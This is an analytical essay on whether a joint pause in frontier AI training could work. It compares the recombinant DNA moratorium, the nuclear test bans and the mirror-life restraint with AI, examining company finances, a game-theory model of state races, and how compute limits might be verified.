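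Waiting barely reduced that income, because a patent application needs no new experiments and the owner can charge users whenever they begin. The moratorium also did not cover the most valuable part of the field, which was using bacteria that carried a human gene to make drugs such as insulin. Berg's committee had asked only for careful thought before joining animal DNA to bacterial DNA. No company yet depended on the method. Boyer and the venture capitalist Robert Swanson founded Genentech in April 1976, more than a year after Asilomar.

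The insulin race that followed is a better test of restraint under commercial pressure. The NIH guidelines of June 1976 did not bind companies. In early 1977 a group at the University of California, San Francisco, cloned the rat insulin gene in a plasmid the NIH had not yet certified. The researchers destroyed the clones and repeated the work with an approved plasmid, but the breach became public later that year and embarrassed the field. In 1978 a Harvard team had to go to a high-containment military laboratory in England to try to clone the human gene. Genentech and its academic partners avoided most of this trouble by synthesizing the human genes chemically, and they announced bacterial human insulin that September.

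The early history of genetic engineering supports the critics more than the dates alone suggest. The moratorium held while profits were distant. Once a valuable product was in sight, at least one laboratory broke the rules that had replaced the moratorium, and those rules constrained university scientists more than the company competing with them. Still, most researchers followed the guidelines, including many whom the NIH could not compel, so neither episode amounts to a collapse.

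### What the weapons laboratories got in return

Nuclear tests were not a commercial product, but testing had powerful supporters in the armed forces and the weapons laboratories. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed forces, backed the 1963 treaty on condition that the United States kept up a vigorous programme of underground tests, maintained strong laboratories, improved its monitoring and stayed ready to test in the atmosphere again if the treaty failed. Kennedy agreed. The United States went on to carry out roughly twice as many tests after the treaty as before.

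The Clinton administration made a similar bargain in the 1990s, when it paired its support for a comprehensive test ban with a large research programme that gave the laboratories work checking warheads with supercomputers and lasers. In both cases, a government that wanted a limit compensated the institutions that would lose by it. It could do so easily because it was both their only customer and the party signing the treaty. No government has that relationship with AI companies, which earn their income from thousands of businesses and are partly owned by the public.

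### Anthropic's accounts

Anthropic provides the best figures for the AI side because it has had to publish its accounts. Its stock-market debut in November 2026 was the largest on record, according to Prothom Alo's *Anthropic valued at $1.5 trillion as IPO raises record $81 billion*. The table also draws on Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* and Zvi Mowshowitz's close reading of the prospectus, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*.

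| | Amount | Kind of source |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue in 2023 | $41 million | Company statement, via Mint |
| Revenue, January to September 2026 | $33 billion | Company statement, via Mint |
| Annualised revenue at the end of October 2026 | $81 billion | Company statement, via Prothom Alo |
| Cash and short-term investments, June 2026 | $131.7 billion | Company statement, via Mowshowitz |
| Long-term purchases and leases, mostly of computing | $900.9 billion | Company statement, via Mint |
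| Raised in the November share sale | $81.3 billion | Press report, Prothom Alo |
| Value of the company, counting stock options | About $1.5 trillion | Press report, Prothom Alo |

Genentech raised about $35 million when it went public in 1980, or some $140 million in today's money. Anthropic raised nearly 600 times as much. Genentech's listing also came more than five years after the moratorium, so the difference in commercial stakes between the two debates is even larger.

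The size of these sums does not show that Anthropic cannot wait. Anthropic must pay part of the $900.9 billion whatever happens to its business. TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions* puts that part at $417 billion or more, and a Wall Street Journal report quoted by Mowshowitz puts it at about $450 billion over seven to ten years. Spread evenly, $450 billion is $45 billion to $64 billion a year. The cash Anthropic held in June would cover two to three years of those payments with no sales, and it could keep selling its existing models during a pause on training.

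Outside shareholders also cannot simply order the company to go faster, because its seven founders together hold one special share that carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters. The founders have money at stake themselves. Mint reports that each planned to sell about $250 million of stock in the offering.

Investors have influence because they can decide whether to provide the next round of financing. Anthropic expects to need far more computing power, and it warns in the prospectus that its suppliers rely on borrowed money to buy chips, so higher borrowing costs could delay or reduce the capacity it has ordered. Google and Amazon are Anthropic's shareholders, suppliers and resellers. A pause would therefore also affect companies that train no frontier models for Anthropic but have built data centres expecting it to grow. Boyer's laboratory had no comparable network of contracts in 1974.

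### Waiting alone and waiting together

A company that paused alone could lose much of its revenue. TechCentral.ie reports that more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in its latest quarter came from models less than six months old. If Anthropic alone paused for six months, it would end the pause with no models that new, while its rivals would have them. Based on third-quarter revenue of $16.96 billion, more than $13 billion a quarter would be at risk, though customers would not all leave at once.

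A pause that bound every competitor would cost much less. Suppose it delayed all of a company's future profits by *T* years and changed nothing else. If investors discount future money at a yearly rate *r*, a company worth *V* would lose

*V* × (1 − (1 + *r*)^−*T*)

At a 10% discount rate, a half-year pause would reduce a $1.5 trillion valuation by about $70 billion, or under 5%. Adding the cost of half a year of fixed computing contracts, as if every chip sat idle, raises the loss to about 7%. This is an overestimate because existing models would continue to sell and the chips could serve those customers. Anthropic's expected valuation had already fallen by more, from $2 trillion in mid-August to roughly $1.5 trillion by the time of the prospectus, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*.

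The same formula gives a loss of about 61% for a ten-year pause. The commercial objection is therefore fairly weak against a joint pause of the length the Future of Life Institute proposed in 2023, but strong against a halt like the one the 2025 treaty drafters expected might last decades. Most people who raise the objection do not say how long a pause they have in mind.

Since Anthropic's June statement, which TRT World covered, company heads have in effect distinguished waiting alone from waiting together. In September, after Amodei's essay, the leaders of the four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of one another. Berkowitz (2026) described their new position in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* as safety over growth "even at a cost". None of them had yet borne such a cost as a result of the endorsement.

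There is some evidence that an AI company will pause work at commercial cost even if its rivals do not. OpenAI announced in August that it was pausing some model work after finding that its next model, Astra, might pose critical cybersecurity risks. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that both OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing for share listings, and that Anthropic had insisted days earlier that it did not need to slow down because its safety measures were good enough. OpenAI's decision is evidence against the claim that a company with investors can never wait. It is a weaker model for a general pause, because OpenAI paused only part of its work over a specific danger in its own product, and an accident would have hurt the company too.

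A binding rule does not depend on anyone's goodwill. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used its export control powers to order Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals' access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic disputed the reasoning but withdrew both models from all customers, according to Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026). Anthropic had filed for its share listing less than two weeks earlier. The order shows that a government can interrupt an AI company's sales at a financially awkward time and be obeyed. It is not a precedent for a cap on all companies' training, because it applied to one company and concerned access to finished models.

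Supporters of a pause add that the rule would need to cover only a few firms, because few can afford frontier training. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, called such training "a really big upfront cost", as Buntz (2026) reported in *Anthropic floats a pause on AI development*. Anthropic spent nearly $9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026.

Companies that follow the leading AI developers do not need to spend as much. TechCentral.ie cites Epoch AI's estimate that open models, which anyone can download, trail closed ones by about four months on average. One open model, from the Chinese company Moonshot, costs half as much to use as Anthropic's best model. If a six-month pause applied only to the leaders, the developers of open models could catch up before it ended. Overtaking the leaders would be harder, because developers who learn from a leader's models have less to learn from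 once the leader stops advancing. Anthropic estimates that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers who broke its terms of service, and Mint says these probably include laboratories that train their own models on Claude's answers.

### Who gains from a pause

The opposite charge is that leading companies want a pause because they would profit from it. Critics most often cite the timing of Anthropic's June statement. On 1 June, a week after raising $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion, Anthropic announced that it had confidentially submitted its draft registration for a share sale. *When AI builds itself*, which called for the option to pause, appeared on 4 June, and Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June. The Fudan researchers argue that a reputation for safety sets Anthropic apart from its rivals, and that figures meant to alarm the public about the speed of progress also advertise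 the company's technical lead.

Others have made the charge more bluntly. Holger Mueller, an analyst at Constellation Research, asked whether Anthropic wanted to freeze the market as it is or slow its competitors to gain room for itself. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* quotes Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, who wrote of the July letter's signatories, "They could just stop." The Ukrainian outlet 24 Kanal reports that the entrepreneur Brian Roemmele called Amodei's September essay a stock-market pitch, and also notes that developers face heavy liability if their systems cause a large cyberattack. According to El Español, the economist Paul Krugman suspected that Altman and Musk changed their minds because they expected Democrats to win control of Congress.

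This charge is hard to reconcile with the claim that investors will never allow a pause. If a pause raises the value of leading companies, their shareholders should welcome one, and the commercial obstacle largely disappears. Both claims can hold only if companies benefit from calling for a pause but not from having one. On that view, they can safely ask for a joint halt because they expect it never to happen.

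Whether a pause would benefit the leading developers depends on where it sets the limit. A rule like the one in the 2023 letter, which stopped only training beyond the best existing model, would let every follower catch up. The treaty drafts of 2025 would instead protect the leaders. They ban new training runs above 10^24 FLOP but let owners keep using models trained with hundreds of times as much compute, so newcomers could not lawfully match those models until algorithms improved. The drafters work for a non-profit and have no such products to protect, but that clause gives opponents who worry about entrenched companies a stronger argument than the date of a share filing does.

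The three-day gap is weak evidence by itself. The Fudan researchers describe Anthropic's warnings as a campaign that goes back at least to 2025, and a company that constantly warns of danger will also do so in the week it files for a listing. They put more weight on Amodei's not having signed the 2023 letter. On the other side, Anthropic refused earlier in 2026 to drop its ban on using Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon declared it a supply chain risk. In the resulting lawsuit, Anthropic claimed this would cost it billions of dollars in revenue. A plaintiff has reason to put its losses high, and the Fudan researchers treat the dispute as part of the company's image-building, but the potential loss of revenue counts against that explanation.

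Some commentators thought the companies were short of cash. A column in ynet, *עמק הסיליקון גילה שה-AI מסוכן. בדיוק בזמן שנגמר לו הכסף* ("Silicon Valley discovered that AI is dangerous, just when its money ran out"), argues that safety gives companies a flattering excuse for delays and heavy spending. Anthropic's $131.7 billion in June makes that motive unlikely in its case. The column argues more convincingly that licensing and compulsory tests would be a tolerable expense for a giant but could shut out a small company, much as drug regulation protects established manufacturers.

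The prospectus helps test the idea that safety was mainly a message for investors. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that Anthropic told investors its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". According to TechCentral.ie, the company also warned that its safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors without similar limits. Mowshowitz, who worries about those catastrophic risks, thought that Anthropic had played them down and tried to sound like a normal company. If he is right, Anthropic warned investors less strongly than it had warned the public, which is the opposite of what the sales-pitch theory predicts.

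Mowshowitz read Anthropic's core business plan as getting AI to improve AI, with a warning that rivals would win if the company failed at it. In June, Anthropic had named the same process as its reason for wanting the option to pause. A treaty forbidding that process, as Khanna proposes, would take away the plan on which investors had just valued the company at $1.5 trillion, a greater loss than a six-month delay in profits.

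## How many companies, researchers and states would have to agree

A joint pause would put each AI company at much less of a disadvantage than stopping alone, but only if it covered every company that could take the lead. Opponents say too many parties would have to agree. About 140 people settled the recombinant DNA rules at Asilomar, and three governments negotiated the 1963 test ban, whereas AI has many thousands of researchers in companies, universities and government laboratories around the world. A related objection is that the biologists of 1974 knew their leaders and cared what colleagues thought of them, while AI researchers are too scattered and divided to restrain themselves.

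Both descriptions fit AI as a field, but a pause needs cooperation only from those who could do what it forbids. The size of that group depends on what the pause covers.

### Who could carry out a frontier training run

According to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, "a handful of companies" build the most powerful systems. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) names the five developers with the most computing power, all of them American: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI. Epoch also counts six leading Chinese firms, which together earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do. That makes eleven companies under two governments. *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026), an opinion article in The Korea Times, puts the United States' share of the world's AI computing capacity at roughly 75%, China's at 15% and the European Union's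 at about 5%. On these rough figures, a deal between Washington and Beijing would cover about 90% of the world's capacity.

The people who had to agree to the recombinant DNA moratorium were harder to identify. Berg's committee had no list of the laboratories that could use Cohen and Boyer's method, so its letter had to persuade whoever read it.

The count stays small only at the very top, however. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot, a Chinese company, used 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train Kimi K2.5, which it released in January 2026. The model scored about the same on Epoch's index of capabilities as Grok 4, which came out six months earlier and took roughly 86 times as much computation, by an estimate that Epoch itself labels speculative. At 10^15 operations a second for each chip, the rate that the 2025 treaty drafters assume for an H100, a thousand chips could do the Kimi run in about two months:

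5.8 × 10^24 ÷ (1,000 × 10^15) = 5.8 × 10^6 seconds ≈ 67 days

Those chips would have cost about $31 million in 2025. That figure excludes salaries, failed experiments and whatever Moonshot learned from other companies' models, but a great many organisations could afford $31 million. Epoch AI also thinks that frontier developers probably account for less than half of AI computing power. A government could still reach many of the users through a few owners, since Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of AI computing power at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count.

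A rule like the one in the 2023 letter would have to bind about a dozen companies at first. A cap at 10^24 FLOP would have to bind anyone with a thousand good chips and enough time for a long training run. Epoch AI warns that any rule based on a computation threshold must either cope with a large number of models or raise the threshold over time, but the treaty drafters want to lower it.

Followers are also close behind. Open models trail closed ones by four months on average, a gap in capability about as large as that between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch estimates a lag of six to seven months for hacking skills. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, measured four to seven months for GLM-5.2, a Chinese open model released in June, and notes that the gap used to be six to ten. Its US counterpart, CAISI, tested the same model and found it "significantly less capable" at cyber tasks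 than the strongest closed American models. The two findings are compatible because models improve a lot in a few months. All these lags compare models that testers can access, and a laboratory's unreleased models may be further ahead.

Agreements that are easier for governments to sign can involve more parties to watch. According to The Times of Israel's *The problem with slowing down AI*, Amodei thought in the September essay that the most feasible deal with China would be a ban on narrow and obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. He thought an agreement to test models before release would be harder, and a speed limit on AI that improves itself harder still. But a ban on dangerous uses would have to cover everyone who can run a capable model, including the small groups that worry Bill Gates in Mint's *Bill Gates raises AI safety alarm*, while a speed limit on self-improvement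 would for now concern perhaps a dozen companies.

### How a scattered field restrained itself

In 2023 more than 27,000 people signed a letter calling for a pause and no leading laboratory stopped, which supports the view that AI researchers cannot restrain themselves. However, the training runs belong to companies and individual researchers could not have stopped them, so how scattered the research community is matters less than it seems. It does matter a good deal for a pause that also restricts research on better algorithms, as the 2025 treaty drafts do, because anyone with an idea and a modest number of chips can do such research. Biologists' habits of restraint would be very useful for that kind of pause.

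Researchers in another scattered field have recently held back from work on mirror life, a hypothetical kind of organism built from mirror images of the molecules that all known life uses. Our DNA twists to the right and our proteins consist of left-handed parts. Immune systems, predators and antibiotics mostly recognise molecules by shape, so a mirror bacterium might escape them all.

*No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* (Ornes, 2026) describes how the biologists came to worry. In February 2019, about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists met in Virginia and recommended that the US National Science Foundation fund work towards mirror bacteria. One of them, John Glass, says that the chemists did not know how close the biologists were to building cells, the biologists did not know how large the chemists' mirror molecules had become, and no immunologist attended. Open Philanthropy,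 a foundation, was already looking into the danger and paid the MIT biologist Kevin Esvelt to study it. In February 2022, Esvelt told David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist, about his fears over dinner, hoping to hear that he was wrong. Relman consulted ecologists and immunologists, who did not reassure him either. A larger group spent late 2023 and early 2024 trying to refute the claim that mirror cells would threaten human existence, and failed.

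In December 2024, 38 scientists published a warning about mirror life in *Science*. Its lead author, Kate Adamala, had shared the original grant. Researchers who barely knew of each other's work did agree, but it took five years and a foundation's funding. They had that much time because nobody could yet build a mirror cell. The scientists thought the capability was "at least a decade away", according to The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*.

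### Matthan's five conditions

Rahul Matthan, a partner at the law firm Trilegal, asked in a 2026 column for Mint why the mirror-life moratorium had worked when the 2023 AI letter had not. He attributed its success to five conditions and argued that AI meets none of them. He also presented the mirror-life scientists as following Asilomar's example, so it is fair to apply his conditions to the older cases too.

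| Condition | Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | Test bans | AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The field agrees that the harm could not be contained | No: most of the work resumed because biologists trusted containment | No: scientists disputed how harmful fallout was | No |
| No commercial money in the dangerous work | Nearly: a patent application, but no product | Yes: governments ran the tests | No |
| A community small enough to coordinate | Yes | Yes, if the members are governments: three in 1963, two in 1974 | Thousands of researchers, but about eleven leading companies |
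| No state has staked its position on being first | Yes | No | No |
| Pioneers willing to abandon their own work | Yes, for seven months | No: the weapons laboratories went on testing underground | Some favour a joint slowdown; none has given up the work |

Matthan writes that if the five conditions had not all held, some scientists might still be trying to build mirror life. That may be right about mirror life, but it is too strict as a general rule. The biologists of 1974 halted experiments without agreeing that recombinant DNA was uncontainable. The test bans meet only two of the conditions and completely fail the one about state rivalry, yet the parties have mostly kept to the limits. The conditions better explain why scientists could halt mirror-life research without any law. Where rivals or investors want the work to continue, governments have to impose a halt, and Matthan does not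 discuss a treaty. For AI he recommends transparency after release, tests of capability and more skilled regulators.

Matthan's verdict on AI is strongest on money and the two governments. TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* quotes President Trump's view that "whoever wins AI, wins". Matthan's estimate of the community's size counts the whole field, but a frontier pause would need only a small part of it. He is right that the founders of the laboratories mattered more than Hinton or Bengio, and that those founders were not interested in 2023. Amodei, Altman and Musk have since supported a slower pace, but only if rivals slow down too, which is a much smaller step than Adamala took in giving up her own project.

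Scientists also agree less about mirror life than the column suggests. Ting Zhu, who makes mirror-image molecules at Westlake University in China, told Ornes that such organisms lie far beyond present science, and he and others think a broad moratorium on early research is premature. Andrew Ellington of the University of Texas doubts the danger, arguing in Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn* that a mirror bacterium would compete badly with ordinary ones and would not survive well. Even the worried scientists disagree about where to stop. Adamala would draw the line at mirror ribosomes, the machinery that would let a cell make mirror proteins, while Zhu wants to build them because they could produce drugs. The agreement that Matthan admires covers the finished organism, which nobody can make, and weakens as the research in question gets closer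 to what people are actually doing.

Accounts also differ on whether anyone still wants to create mirror life. Scientists and policy specialists writing in Think Global Health know of no researcher who has it as a long-term goal. Homeland Security Newswire's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, summarising a report by the think tank RAND, mentions laboratories that say they aim to build a viable mirror cell. States had also shown some interest. Chinese and German public funders had paid for major projects in mirror biology, though neither country had tied its national prestige to their success.

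The Carnegie Endowment has a simpler explanation for the restraint, which is that mirror bacteria seem to offer little that anyone wants, whereas nuclear weapons gave their owners a strategic advantage. The biologists who met in 2019 would have disagreed, because they hoped to use mirror microbes to produce drugs, but chemists can make many of the useful molecules without a living cell. If Carnegie is right, the moratorium held because people gave up little by observing it, and its success under five favourable conditions is weak evidence that a moratorium would hold for a technology that companies and armies want very much.

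### France, China and the 1963 treaty

Sandeep Shukla, who directs the International Institute of Information Technology in Hyderabad, argues in Mint's *US-China rivalry threatens global AI safeguards* (2026) that other states might refuse an AI pause even if the United States and China agreed on one. Israel has never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and he expects some countries could likewise go on developing advanced AI outside any accord.

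France and China refused to sign the partial test ban, which both saw as a way for the existing powers to protect their lead. France had tested its first bomb in 1960, and China tested its first in October 1964, fourteen months after the signing in Moscow. France went on testing in the atmosphere until 1974 and China until 1980.

Fallout declined even though France and China kept testing in the atmosphere. The UN's scientific committee on atomic radiation estimates that all atmospheric tests had a combined explosive power of about 440 megatons. France and China account for about 31 of those, or 7%. The treaty's three original parties produced the rest, nearly all of it before they signed. The committee estimates that the average dose people received from fallout peaked in 1963 and then dropped steeply.

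Three features made it tolerable that France and China initially stayed out of the test ban. Fallout is cumulative, so a treaty that stops most tests prevents most of the harm. Both countries were also minor nuclear powers, and the treaty did not help them overtake the superpowers, which kept improving their warheads through underground tests. Finally, both eventually accepted limits on testing. Australia and New Zealand took France to the International Court of Justice in 1973, France moved its tests underground after the summer of 1974, and both France and China signed the comprehensive ban in 1996.

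Many supporters of an AI pause, including the 2025 treaty drafters, think none of this would carry over, because a single uncontrolled superintelligence, built by anyone, would be enough to cause a catastrophe. RAND's *Mirror Life* makes the same argument for preventing the creation of mirror bacteria "by anyone, anywhere", because the knowledge would spread once one laboratory had succeeded. It also warns that a strategy confined to American allies could provoke the competition it was meant to prevent, which is a reason to start with China.

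The argument has a gap, though. Suppose each developer that carries on has a chance *q* of causing the disaster, independently of the others. With *n* developers, the chance that at least one does so is

1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*

If each developer has a 5% chance of causing a disaster, ten developers produce a risk of about 40%, and two produce a risk of about 10%. A pause with two holdouts would then be well worth having, even though either holdout could still cause a disaster. If each developer's chance is 50%, the same pause reduces the risk only from 99.9% to 75%. These figures treat the developers' chances as independent, which they are not, because real developers copy one another's methods and mistakes, but the value of a partial pause still depends on the risk per developer. Rejecting any pause with holdouts makes sense for someone like Yudkowsky, who thinks that humanity will go extinct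 if anyone builds superhuman AI with today's methods, but not for someone who puts the risk at a few per cent per developer.

Even on the darker view, a pause with holdouts would buy time, and the amount depends on who stays out. Let the leaders be *D* years from a dangerous capability when they stop, and let the best holdout be *g* years behind them and progress at *k* times their former speed. The delay is

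(*D* + *g*) ÷ *k* − *D*

If *D* is two years and a holdout is four months behind the leaders, a pause gains only four months if the holdout matches the leaders' former pace, and over two and a half years if it moves at half that pace. Amodei wrote in September that "even an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk if people used it to make AI safer. Under these assumptions, gaining one extra year requires the holdout to progress at no more than about 78% of the leaders' former pace.

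China might manage that speed, since it has its own chips and six strong companies. A country with a very small share of the remaining computing capacity probably could not, especially once there were no new American or Chinese models to learn from. The closest equivalent to the 1963 test ban would be an agreement that covered both the United States and China and tolerated Europe or India staying outside for some years. It would be harder to sustain than the test ban, because better algorithms would keep reducing the number of chips a holdout needed and the parties would have no equivalent of underground testing to keep them ahead. If China itself were the holdout, the leaders would have strong reasons not to stop. Amodei, who is asking for a slowdown, thinks a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger" to the world, so he would not accept a slowdown that left China out.

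### When a pause would serve a state's own interest

Whether any of these parties would want to join is a separate question from how many there are. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues examined it using game theory in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a May 2026 preprint. Critics of a moratorium on superintelligence say that each state does best by racing, whatever the others do. Roussel and colleagues looked for conditions under which that is no longer true.

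In their model, two states each choose once whether to pause or race. Winning safely is worth 1. Losing to a rival that keeps control of its AI is worth 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage and runs from 0 (the loser shares fully in the benefits) to 1 (the winner takes everything). If the winner loses control, both states suffer a cost *C*, which can be larger than 1. Racing improves a state's chance of winning, but a state that races and wins loses control 15% of the time, while a state that pauses never does.

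When the rival pauses, pausing is the better reply if

0.15 × (1 + *C*) ≥ *W* × *G*

where *G* is the share of a racing state's wins that it would not have had without racing. The left side is what a winner risks by hurrying, and the right side is what hurrying gets it.

With two equal states, a winner that takes everything, and the paper's lower setting for how uncertain the route to superintelligence is, racing against a pausing rival lifts a state's chance of winning from 50% to about 82%. That makes *G* 0.39, so the state should pause if *C* is at least 1.6. This means losing control must be at least 1.6 times as bad as winning is good, with both measured against the position of a state that loses the race but stays safe. If the rival races, the state should pause only when *C* exceeds about 8.9. When *C* is between 1.6 and 8.9, each state will pause if it trusts the other to, and race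 if it does not. Roussel and colleagues call this the world of Trust, and it is the assurance game that the biologists of 1974 seem to have played. Below 1.6 both states race, and above 8.9 both pause without needing any promise.

Agreement is harder when one state has a lead. If that state is far enough ahead to win 88% of the time when both pause, it will pause even against a racing rival once *C* passes about 1.4, because it has the most to lose. The laggard holds out until *C* reaches 3.6, since racing is its only real chance of winning. Roussel and colleagues call the range in between Subversion. There, the leader pauses and the laggard races to take advantage, which is a small-scale version of the holdout problem.

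With equal states, cutting *W* from 1 to 0.7 helps by lowering the threshold from 1.6 to 0.8. Doubling the uncertainty about what superintelligence requires has the same effect, because neither side can then be sure that a sprint would succeed.

The results depend heavily on the 15% figure. Roussel and colleagues base it on surveys, including one of more than 2,700 AI researchers in which between 38% and 51% saw at least a 10% chance of such a disaster. They also use it to set how much speed a racing state gains, so in the model a state that takes less risk also gains less speed. But a government might believe that racing adds only 1% risk and still gives the full head start, in which case it would need *C* to be about 38 before it paused.

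The model also leaves out the losses from delay. When both states pause, one of them still ends up with a safe superintelligence worth just as much. That suits a short halt for safety work, but a ban lasting decades would mean giving up the benefits for all that time.

Roussel and colleagues expect that more than two players would leave less room for a moratorium, but they do not work this out. Their formula extends easily to more states if all the states are equal and all the others pause. The threshold rises from 1.6 with two states to about 2.5 with three and 3.7 with ten, and never exceeds 4.2. But every state has to meet the threshold, which becomes less likely as states are added. If each has a 90% chance of caring enough, independently of the rest, the chance that all of them do is 81% with two states and 35% with ten.

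The preprint has other limits, several of which Roussel and colleagues list. In its model, states choose once instead of reacting to each other over years, each government acts as a single decision-maker with no elections to win, and the race ends when anyone succeeds. The model also leaves out whether a state could detect a rival's cheating. Two of the seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which called for a ban on superintelligence in October 2025.

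In the model, governments respond to the cost they perceive, and Roussel and colleagues argue that this cost is rising. They cite the 2023 letter, polls, the declaration that 28 countries signed at Britain's AI safety summit that November, and the safety institutes that several governments then founded. These show concern, but a government can found an institute without believing that catastrophe outweighs victory. More recent official statements suggest the opposite trend. Trump's "whoever wins AI, wins" amounts to setting *W* at 1, and a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman responded to the September calls for a slowdown by complaining of "fearmongering".

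## Whether a training run can be detected as a nuclear test can

A pause between rivals will last only if each can tell whether the other is cheating. Critics of the test-ban comparison think the precedent fails because training runs are harder to detect than nuclear tests. An underground nuclear explosion shakes the ground and may release radioactive gas, and instruments thousands of kilometres away can record both. A training run takes place in a data centre, where chips training a forbidden model look much like chips answering customers' questions, and improvements to algorithms leave no physical trace.

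Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* (2026) contrasts verifying AI models with verifying the 1987 missile treaty. The treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which had an identical first stage, so inspectors measured neutrons to tell them apart. No detector can show whether an AI model will follow orders. However, enforcing a training cap does not require predicting a model's behaviour. Inspectors would need to know how many chips ran, for how long and on what kind of work.

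Muhammad Amir's version of the objection, in *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t* (Australian Institute of International Affairs), applies more directly to a cap. He writes that a warhead programme needs rare materials and visible facilities, whereas AI needs data, algorithms, computing power and talent, all spread across the world economy.

### How distant instruments detect a test

An explosion pushes the surrounding rock outwards in every direction, which produces strong compression waves. In an earthquake, two blocks of rock slide past each other, which produces relatively more of the slower shear and surface waves. Seismologists tell a test from an earthquake by comparing the compression waves with the slower ones.

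The 1996 treaty provides for 321 monitoring stations and 16 laboratories. Of the stations, 170 record seismic waves, 60 pick up low-frequency sound from explosions in the air, and 11 pick up sound from explosions under water. The other 80 sample the air for radioactive particles, and half are also meant to measure xenon, a gas that can seep out of an underground test. About nine in ten of the planned facilities now work.

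North Korea's first test, in October 2006, yielded less than a kiloton. More than twenty seismic stations recorded it, and two weeks later a station at Yellowknife in northern Canada detected xenon. After the second test, in 2009, the monitoring network found no radioactive trace, and experts had to rely on the seismic record.

A tester can also muffle the signal. In 1966 American scientists set off a small nuclear device in a cavity that an earlier explosion had left in a Mississippi salt dome, and the seismic waves were about seventy times weaker than those the same explosion would have produced in solid rock. Very small tests may escape the network, which is one reason nobody has settled the American accusations against Russia and China. Remote detection of nuclear tests therefore has a lower limit too, but a weapons designer learns much less from an explosion below that limit than from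 a large one, so the tests that matter most are the easiest to detect.

### The threshold treaty's sixteen-year wait

Detection was much less reliable when governments negotiated the early bans. Daley writes in War on the Rocks that in 1963 seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, and that inspections that might have settled doubtful cases could also be used for espionage.

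The treaty of 1974 set a harder task, because it required each side to judge how large the other's explosions were. Seismologists estimate the yield *Y* from the magnitude *m* of the seismic signal:

*m* = *a* + *b* log₁₀ *Y*

The constants depend on the rock, because the hot rock beneath the American test site in Nevada absorbs more of the wave energy than the cold, hard rock beneath the Soviet site in Kazakhstan. Commonly used values are *a* = 3.92 and *b* = 0.81 for Nevada, and *a* = 4.45 and *b* = 0.75 for Kazakhstan. A lawful Soviet test of 150 kilotons would have a magnitude of about 6.1, and an analyst who used the Nevada values would estimate its yield at more than 450 kilotons.

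American analysts knew that they had to correct for this, but they argued for years about how much. The 1974 protocol required the two governments to exchange data on geology and past yields, which would have narrowed the range of estimates, but only when they ratified the treaty. The dispute therefore discouraged ratification, which would have helped to resolve it. From 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that the Soviet Union had probably broken the treaty's 150-kiloton limit. In 1988 Congress's own Office of Technology Assessment found the Soviet tests consistent with that limit.

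The United States wanted to measure yields on site, with a cable in a hole close to the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable as it spreads, and scientists can calculate the size of the explosion from the wave's speed. The Soviet government preferred seismic methods. In August and September 1988 the two sides tried both methods in the Joint Verification Experiment. Soviet scientists measured an American test in Nevada, and American scientists measured a Soviet one in Kazakhstan. The governments signed new protocols in June 1990, and the treaty entered into force that December, seven weeks after the last Soviet test.

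People who want an AI treaty use this kind of history to argue that verification technology makes agreements possible. The Center for Humane Technology, a US non-profit that campaigns on the harms of technology, says that limits on nuclear weapons were impossible until engineers had built the tools to verify them. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, a newsletter post that followed the July 2026 letter, cites the joint experiments as a model. The 1974 treaty supports this argument only in part. The uncertainty over yields was real, but American engineers had developed the cable method years before 1988. The new factor by then was that both governments wanted an agreement. They had observed the limit since 1976 with no agreed way of checking it, so some restraint came before verification.

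### Inspecting inside a state and checking between states

In *Trust, but P(verify)*, a 2026 newsletter article, Ankit Panda and James McKeon argue that the main obstacles to verifying nuclear limits have been political, both at home and abroad, and that this will probably be true of AI. Panda has also written on where the nuclear comparison misleads.

Panda and McKeon separate two kinds of verification that AI writers often conflate. The IAEA checks that a state's civilian nuclear programme stays civilian. In arms control, states check each other's compliance with agreed limits. This second kind can be extremely intrusive, as under the 1987 missile treaty, or entirely remote, as with the monitoring stations of the 1996 test ban.

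A compute cap agreed by the United States and China would require each government to police its own companies and to verify that the other was doing the same. Most technical proposals address how governments would police companies. The monitoring stations of the 1996 test ban treaty help states check on each other, and they are an attractive model because they require little cooperation from the state under suspicion. A comparable network could detect training runs from abroad only if the runs were very large.

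Panda and McKeon advise AI researchers to define terms and procedures carefully, bring in technical advisers, and do the technical work before a political opening appears. The advice to prepare early fits the history of the threshold treaty, since the cable method and decades of seismic research were available when an agreement became politically possible. Panda and McKeon also argue that good verification helps governments avoid planning for the worst case. Uncertainty about an adversary can drive expensive preparations, so verification has some value even where it leaves room for doubt.

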